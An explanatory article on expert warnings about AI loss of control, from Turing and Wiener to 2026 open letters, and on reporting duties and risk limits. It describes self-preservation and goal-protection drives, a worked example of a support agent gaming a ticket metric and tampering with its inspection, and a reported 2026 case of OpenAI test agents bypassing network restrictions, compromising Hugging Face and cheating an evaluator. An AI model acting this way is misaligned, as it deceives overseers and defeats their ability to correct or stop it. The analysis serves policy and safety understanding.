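# Expert warnings about dangerous AI, and the reporting duties and risk limits that followed

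## What the warnings claim and what the rules try to do

Since the early 1950s, scientists have warned that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Since 2023, executives and researchers at the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have given the same warning, and lawmakers have begun to respond. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have rules for these companies. Most of the rules require a company to disclose something, such as its plan for handling severe risks or an accident that has happened, and fewer rules cap the risk itself.

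### Frontier models, agents and the stages of development

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. A single general model can translate a letter, write software and answer chemistry questions, whereas older AI programs did one job each. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, frontier models are the largest and most powerful systems in development, and one could help cure a disease or design the next pandemic. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves, so laws need a fixed test, usually the amount of computation used to train the model.

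An AI agent is a model that someone has set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works out a plan and carries it out, often with nobody approving the individual steps. A bad step can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if a person acts on it.

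The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the making of such a system into stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns patterns from that data by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. Further training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check as correct. Developers alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software and either use it inside the company or release it to customers and the public. After release, they monitor its performance and update it. In practice, the stages overlap a good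 deal.

Each rule applies at some point in this sequence. Companies use most of the computation during training, so that stage largely determines whether a law covers the model. Developers usually have to publish test results at release, while a duty to report accidents can also apply during internal use. If a developer releases the weights for anyone to download, an order to withdraw the model comes too late because nobody can recall the copies.

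### Three dangers

Misuse occurs when a model works as designed but a person uses it to cause harm. In late 2025 attackers used Claude Code, a programming agent from the US company Anthropic, in cyberattacks. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, reports that the attackers were allegedly a Chinese state-sponsored group. In the interview, Bengio complained that models have become useful to hackers much faster than anyone has learned to detect and block such use. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

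Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily correct or stop it. The argument for taking it seriously begins with training, where a developer wants a model that does a job well but can reward only what the training program measures. If the measure has a loophole, a model can score well by exploiting it, and training then reinforces that behaviour along with the intended behaviour. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intended.

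The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, says that a system that gives wrong answers out of ignorance improves as it becomes more competent, but one that pursues the wrong goal may become worse because it plans better. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the passage. A real loss of control would require a misaligned goal together with the capability to pursue it and an environment that leaves room to do so.

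The panel believes that all three came together in the summer of 2026. Its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and testing bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, with no human directing the individual steps. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the incident was above all a failure of corporate oversight.

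Whether the episode counts as loss of control depends partly on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop these agents. The UN panel's definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is looser and covers cases where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, similarly considers whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The summer's events come much closer to meeting these two definitions, because the restrictions failed to constrain the agents for a time.

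The remaining danger can arise even if no AI system disobeys. People may hand over one decision after another to AI systems, because the systems perform well and because competitors are doing the same, until nobody can correct them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the usual term for this, passive loss of control, and contrasts it with active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts both under one heading. But they call for different remedies, because in the passive case there is no rogue system to switch off.

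In software, for example, AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Each company has a reason to keep raising that share, because requiring people to write and read every line would make it slower than its rivals. The people who could have repaired the code by hand may move on or fall out of practice. Something similar can happen to whole sectors. A few models already underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread through all of them, and repairing it disrupts every application built on that model.

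*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this erosion of human influence could amount to an existential catastrophe, even without any single leap in AI capabilities. A critic replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption deserves scrutiny because AI development relies on working companies, power grids and states. The coding figure is evidence that dependence is growing, but it does not establish that correction has become impossible anywhere.

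A rule that suits one of these dangers can miss another. Restricting who may use a model after release helps against misuse but does nothing about an agent that escapes its test environment before release. Dependence builds up after release, across many customers, and may never produce an event that anyone would think to report.

### What the companies know and governments do not

Governments are poorly placed to judge any of this. A developer knows what data went into its model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this information never leaves the company. Outsiders can't rebuild the model to check, because developing a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Studying the public version only partly helps, because companies also run more capable models internally than the ones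 they sell.

Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to figures cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel finds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors check. Many governments would struggle to use fuller data if they had it, because most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

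Companies have legitimate reasons for some of the secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of a model's weak points would help an attacker. One argument for confidential reports to a public agency is that they can contain details a company could not safely publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that officials could use such reports to design rules that fit the actual risks, other developers could use them to adjust their own precautions, and independent specialists in universities and civil society could use them to advise both.

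Another reason to collect reports in one place is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes. If three companies each caught one agent tampering with the software that monitors it, each company might dismiss its case as a fluke. An agency with all three reports would have grounds to suspect a common cause in how the industry trains its agents.

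A company can only report what it knows, however, and developers do not fully understand their own models. Researchers often cannot determine why a model produced a given output. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. So a developer may report in good faith that a model is safe when it is not.

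### Acting early or acting late

Lawmakers have to decide what to do, and when, on this patchy evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, calls this an evidence dilemma. Because AI changes so quickly, a government that responds early risks entrenching policies that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

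An early rule can become outdated. A law that identifies dangerous models by the computation used to train them may fit the technology of its day, but developers may then find that they can improve a model by giving it more computation when it answers. Waiting also carries risk, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

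According to the California Assembly analysis, critics of AI safety legislation argue that the evidence is still too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. This is a reasonable objection to detailed technical mandates, but a weaker one to a duty to disclose, which leaves engineering choices to the company and produces some of the evidence the critics say is missing.

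California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, roughly follows that reasoning. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain it, the law trusts the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions. It requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and public bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims. The motto "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). However, the campaign group ARI complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

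Gathering evidence first also makes sense if the early accidents are small enough to learn from. If the first unmistakable evidence is a catastrophe, the reports will have served little purpose. Nobody can currently say with confidence which will happen.

### Reporting duties and risk limits

A reporting duty requires someone who knows about a hazard or an accident to tell someone else. Civil aviation has relied on such duties for decades. In the United States, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident, and also after certain incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody was hurt. Investigators look for the cause, and airlines and manufacturers can then correct the same fault in every aircraft of that type. Much of the benefit comes from near misses, which are more common than crashes and let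 investigators find a fault before it causes serious harm.

A risk limit either sets a level of risk that an activity may not exceed or prohibits a kind of system or conduct. In radiation protection, for example, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that the public's exposure from planned activities, excluding medical treatment, stay within 1 millisievert a year. (A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm.) For workers, it recommends an average of no more than 20 millisieverts a year over five years. Many countries have written these or similar limits into law. An employer must keep a worker who has reached the legal limit away from further exposure, even if the employer has recorded the dose accurately.

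A reporting duty does not by itself prohibit the release of a dangerous model. A developer could discover that its new model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, report this truthfully and on time, and release the model the next day without breaking the duty. A separate rule, the fear of lawsuits, public anger, or the company's own policy would have to stop the release. The report may well create those pressures, and they can be strong, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

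Governments have difficulty setting limits for AI largely because its risks are hard to measure. A badge on a worker's coat can record a radiation dose, and long studies of exposed people connect dose with cancer, but AI has no comparable unit. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Limits for AI therefore tend to specify either a kind of conduct or a capability threshold, which is a dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross such thresholds, but they define the thresholds themselves, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that the thresholds lack both standard evaluations and outside verification.

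Reporting duties and risk limits help each other. An authority that receives no reports will rarely learn that someone has crossed a limit, and accumulated reports can show where a limit should be. Radiation limits for workers became stricter over the twentieth century as evidence of harm built up. It is less certain that AI can follow the same path. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, says in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that practices from aviation and medicine may not be enough once agents become more autonomous and harder to monitor. Unlike a cracked turbine blade, which does nothing to evade inspection, the agents in OpenAI's tests cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

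## Warnings before 2023

Most of the argument that humans could lose control of AI predates any program that could hold a useful conversation. Mathematicians familiar with the first computers outlined it. From about 2008, computer scientists and philosophers restated it as separate premises, which makes it easier to see where someone might disagree.

### From Turing to Vinge

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the modern computer before anyone built one, told a BBC radio discussion programme that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip people (*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, 1951). He said machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, and compared this to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that destroyed its machines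 for fear of what they would become. Turing said very little about why a machine that could take control would do so.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that a machine could cause harm by pursuing the goal it was given. He started from programs that learned checkers by studying records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, sometimes with tactics that person had not foreseen. This is harmless in checkers, but a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped months earlier. A machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles might achieve a winning score and destroy the country, if the scoring left out what the country cared about.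 Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

He also saw that an off switch might not help, because the operators of a fast machine could have full power to stop it but no way of knowing in time that they should. They would be like patients with nerve damage who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position.

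I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, added the idea of runaway improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, each machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often omit that condition.

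Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that the intelligence explosion could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1998 he had changed his mind about the 1965 claim. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping.

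In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. I. J. Good, for example, had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

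Vinge also thought that governments could not stop the technology by forbidding it. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else develops the technology first. This argument applies to one country acting alone and has less force against an agreement that every leading country could verify, but Vinge believed that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the technology.

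### The modern form

In Wiener's examples, a machine does harm because someone gave it the wrong purpose. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that the purpose hardly matters. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, uses the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off, so by its own measure being turned off is a very bad outcome. It has a reason to take more computing power and energy, because they would help it play. It also has a reason to protect its goal. If someone turned a book-loving agent into a book-burning one, the later agent would undo what the earlier one was working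 for, so the earlier agent does best by preventing the change.

Omohundro thought that systems able to rewrite themselves would come to resemble the rational agents of economics, which maximise expected utility. These agents multiply the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. Other ways of choosing can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving between the three cities without ever being better off.

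Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

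A modest goal does not remove the problem. Bostrom considered an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still raise the probability that it succeeded by counting them again, and then by building better counting equipment. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking uses up nothing it values.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that testing an AI system may not show whether it is safe. While an agent is weak, cooperating with its makers may be the best way to reach almost any goal, including a bad one. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of how the agent will act once it is strong enough to ignore its makers. Bostrom called the change from cooperating with them to acting against them a "treacherous turn".

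Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that his field defines its task wrongly. The standard approach, he wrote, is to build machines that pursue an objective people have fixed in advance. Such a machine is certain that the objective is correct, so it has no reason to let anyone interfere. Russell proposed building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and that learn about them from what people do.

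Uncertainty about a plan's value can give a robot a reason to let its owner switch it off. Suppose a household robot has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it shows the owner the plan and leaves the off switch within her reach, she stops the bad version, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, for a plan of uncertain value U, asking first is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as much as either acting, E[U], or doing nothing, 0. A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing from asking, because it expects 10 whether it asks or not.

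This depends on the owner judging the robot's plans correctly. If she often stops good plans, the robot may do better by ignoring her. A robot that starts with badly wrong assumptions about her preferences may also become confident too soon. Russell's proposal was a research programme, and the engineering still had to be done.

### The premises

None of these authors set out the whole argument in quite this form, but together their contributions give six premises:

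1. People will build AI systems that far exceed them at planning and acting in the world.
2. Some of these systems will be agents that choose their actions to advance a goal, and the goal will extend some way into the future.
3. Intelligence does not by itself give a system good goals.
4. The goal that an agent ends up with will differ from the one its developers intended, in some way that matters.
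5. For most such goals, an agent does better if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources.
6. The people in charge will not notice and correct the difference before the agent is able to resist them.

If all six premises are true, people will lose control of some agent. The premises support one another to some extent (a more capable agent is also harder to correct), so it would be a mistake to estimate their probabilities independently and multiply them.

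Premises 1, 2, 4 and 6 are empirical predictions about what people will build and how well they will supervise it. Premise 3 is a claim about which minds are possible. No experiment could refute it directly, although it would matter less if ordinary training reliably produced good goals. Premise 5 is partly empirical. It is nearly a truism that a switched-off agent achieves less, but researchers have since begun to run experiments on whether particular trained systems will infer this and act on it.

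### A worked example

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of customer support and tells it to maximise the number of tickets marked "resolved" over the next 52 weeks. The agent can resolve 1,000 tickets a week by answering customers properly. It also has access to the ticket database, where a short script could mark 50,000 a week as resolved, including tickets the agent opened itself. The managers will inspect the system at the end of the first week and shut the agent down if they find the script.

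Honest work scores 52,000 over the year. The script scores 50,000 if the managers find it, and 2.6 million if the agent can defeat the inspection. If the probability that it can is p, running the script and tampering with the inspection has an expected score of 50,000 + 2,550,000p. This is more than 52,000 whenever p is above 1 in 1,275, or about 0.08%.

Deceiving its managers and staying switched on both help this agent maximize its ticket count, so it pursues them without being given either as a goal, as premise 5 predicts. The company made the original mistake, described in premise 4, by counting tickets when it wanted satisfied customers. The agent may understand this, but its instruction gives the managers' real wishes no weight (premise 3). The managers are in the position of Wiener's patient because they are watching the number that the script inflates.

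Premise 1 matters because a weak agent would never think of the script. The clause about the future in premise 2 matters because an agent told to maximise only the first week's tickets would still run the script, but would gain nothing by hiding it from an inspection at the end of that week.

The managers could deduct 10 million points for any tampering they discover. The plan would then be worthwhile only when p is above about 80%. That is a great improvement, but the penalty covers only the kinds of tampering they thought to forbid, and p rises as agents become more capable.

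Omohundro discussed a simpler version, a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess. He proposed defining the goal by what should happen in the world. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because a company can only reward what it can observe.

### Objections and replies

Some philosophers doubted that machines could think. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program that manipulates symbols understands nothing, however well it converses. If he was right, that may settle whether a machine has a mind, but premise 1 concerns what machines can do. Searle allowed that a program might behave exactly like someone who understands, so an agent could empty a bank account without understanding anything in his sense.

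The intelligence explosion is more open to doubt. Chalmers's *The Singularity* treats it as a philosophical argument in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. The gains might shrink with each generation. If the first redesign improves a machine by 10%, the next by 5%, the one after by 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement never gets much beyond 20%. Good's argument does not rule this out. But the six premises do not depend on an explosion, because ordinary research could also produce very capable agents, though more slowly and with more time to notice problems.

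Some people who knew how programs worked objected to premise 2. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess moves it searches, so it makes no sense to imagine the program seizing computers to pursue that goal. The objection is correct about an ordinary chess program, however much computing power it has. It does not apply to an agent with a command line, which can delete files and start programs.

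Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that developers could avoid the problem by building tools that only give advice. Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* that such a tool could still find dangerous solutions if its search were powerful enough. Developers have since gone beyond advice-only tools by building and selling agents, which also take actions.

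A philosopher may object to premise 3 by saying that moral facts exist and that anyone intelligent enough to grasp them would feel bound to act on them. Bostrom answered by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. So even if moral facts exist and motivate whoever fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The reply shows that a brilliant system with a terrible goal is possible, but Bostrom added that this does not show how easy it is to give a system any particular goal.

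Bostrom agreed that a superintelligent machine would probably know what its makers meant, which is many people's first reaction to premise 4. In the ticket example, though, knowing what the managers want mainly helps the agent predict what they will object to. The better hope is to make the developers' intention itself the goal, which is roughly what Russell proposed.

Premise 5 angered Omohundro's audiences the most. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls audience members standing up red in the face. He reduces the argument to the claim that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off if that would mean no chess. Some people resisted the argument because they suspected he was attributing human instincts to machines. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was partly to blame. He observed that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return,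 but most people do it because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. The Singularity Institute, an early AI safety research group, similarly dismissed the robot that resents its low status as science fiction, and attributed the danger to competition for scarce resources.

A stronger objection is that people are intelligent, yet many turn down power and money, and few try to remove every inconsistency from their choices. Bostrom himself partly disagreed with Omohundro. He wrote that an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them, and that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology or faces equally powerful rivals. These objections still allow a weaker claim than Omohundro's, that a capable agent could easily develop these tendencies and developers should not assume that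 it won't. This claim is enough to justify precautions, but it does not show that disaster is likely.

The obvious answer to premise 6 is to confine the machine. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman systems and examining their results before using them. Vinge thought this would fail. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He thought rules built into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. The first argument assumes a prisoner far more capable than its guards, so confinement may still work for weaker systems. The second depends on competition,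 so a rule that bound every competitor would weaken it.

### The 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, held a conference in Puerto Rico and then released an open letter. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Cambridge research centre CSER, the first 70 or so signatories included Russell, Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and all three founders of DeepMind, a company building advanced AI.

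The statement was mild, and its signatories wrote of reaping AI's benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the version printed in *AI Magazine*, ends by saying that research on making AI robust and beneficial is important and timely, and that it could start at once. Musk responded within days by giving $10 million for research grants, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported.

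Two years later the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles. According to a 2023 California resolution, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 leaders in government, industry and academia signed them. Several principles in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* directly address the older argument. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities. Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact.

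Principle 22 comes closest to a risk limit. It would place "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth in their quality or number. This turns Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a rule. But the principles don't define when growth is too rapid or name an authority to decide, so a company could sign them without changing what it does.

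Most earlier writers had asked for even less. Wiener wanted scientists to imagine where the new machines might lead, and Omohundro wanted careful design. There was no agreed method for making a powerful agent safe, so it would have been hard to say what a law should require. Campaigners asked for more where the danger was easier to name. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a separate letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Musk was an early exception in calling for regulation of AI in general. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that they should regulate AI before it did serious harm, because by the time they reacted it would be too late.

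## Warnings from 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, the people who warned about losing control of AI mostly wrote alone, and their few joint statements were mild. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Since then, scientists, executives and company staff have signed a series of joint statements. Their requests have become more detailed, and many of the recent signatories work for the companies they want governments to oversee.

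### Spring 2023

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. The Hustle's *Want to slow AI* reports that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter, warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The signatories included Musk, Bengio and Russell. If the companies refused to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also wanted dedicated regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

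Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this was too little and did not sign. Writing in *Time*, he called for international limits on computing power and said governments should be willing to destroy a data centre by air strike if it broke those limits. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* mentions this proposal.

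The pause did not happen, and no leading developer announced that it had stopped a training run because of the letter. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and said OpenAI was still building on GPT-4 in ways that raised safety questions. In May, during the six-month period, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, which it released in December. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. The letter may have made the subject easier to raise with politicians, but that effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

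At the end of April 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, resigned from Google. *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* (Jackson, 2025) reports that he left so that he could speak openly about the dangers of AI. He had no complaint about Google's conduct. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed this. He proposed no detailed policy, but his standing made the concern much harder to dismiss as science fiction.

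A month later the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New Indian Express, more than 350 researchers and technology executives signed, including Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Neither had signed the pause letter. The new statement didn't commit signatories to any specific action, which is probably why people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. It showed that the heads of leading AI companies considered extinction a risk worth a government's attention.

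### More specific demands

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, an article that Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors published in *Science* in May 2024, described in much more detail what governments should do. The authors estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. They wanted governments to set up well-funded oversight bodies that could act quickly, and to require developers to register their most capable systems and report incidents. Developers would have to show that a system was safe, instead of regulators having to show that it was dangerous. For exceptionally capable future models, the authors wanted governments to be ready to license development and halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

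This list covers nearly all the measures that legislators have argued about since. Two of the authors, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, held senior posts at Google and Meta by July 2026, when both signed the employees' statement.

In June 2024 a smaller group asked for something narrower, a "right to warn". Robins-Early reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed the letter with two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. They argued that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). They asked companies not to make staff sign away the right to criticise their employer over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not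 to punish employees who went public after those channels had failed.

CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a Northwestern University research centre, called the letter disappointing because the signatories focused on non-disclosure agreements instead of describing the dangers. But the agreements were a large part of the problem, because ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and in 2024 most of what worried these employees was legal. If only insiders know about a hazard, a contract that silences them also prevents regulators from learning about it.

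The demands of autumn 2025 were much broader. In September, more than 200 scientists, politicians and others called for binding international "red lines" for AI. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and right, and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

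The pause letter had asked for six months, but this ban could last indefinitely because the signatories set conditions for lifting it instead of a date. They did not say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and a regulator would also need a way to tell whether a company was developing superintelligence or just a better model. The statement is best read as a measure of how many prominent people would accept a ban in principle.

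### The employees' statement of July 2026

Amodei's public position shifted during 2026. In a January essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), he criticised the exaggerated language of some earlier warnings but wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". At the time he proposed transparency laws, more safety research and limits on chip exports to China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. He now wanted governments to have the authority to intervene when a company deploys a system that poses significant risks.

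On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building better ones, roughly the feedback loop that Good described in 1965. The employees saw a real risk that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

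The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if needed. They did not ask for a pause or for slower work on today's models, as Shivam notes in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Some press reports less accurately described the request as a demand to slow AI down.

The signatories started with tools because of competition. Two companies might both prefer a slower race, but each would lose customers and staff if it slowed down alone. Neither will slow down on the other's promise, because it cannot see what the other is doing in its data centres. If outsiders could check how much computation each company was using to train models, the companies could trust each other's promises more. The signatories did not specify such a tool. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that laboratories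 should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

The signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. On the first day, the list held 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, according to a copy made by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nearly a quarter of these first signatories therefore withheld their names, although some of their own executives had signed. Some may have doubted that speaking out was safe for their careers, though people have many reasons for staying anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Notebookcheck's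 *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later counted more than 1,290.

Altman did not sign. In an interview released the same day and quoted in The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown called for after security scare*, he said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. He wanted to avoid the appearance of collusion between companies or of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

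A month later OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 other organisations in a different appeal. The signatories expected AI-enabled cyberattacks to become far more common within months, and asked governments to share intelligence and fund defences. They also wanted frontier developers to help pay for this but named no sums, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). Such defences are useful against both criminals and stray AI agents, but they don't limit what developers may build.

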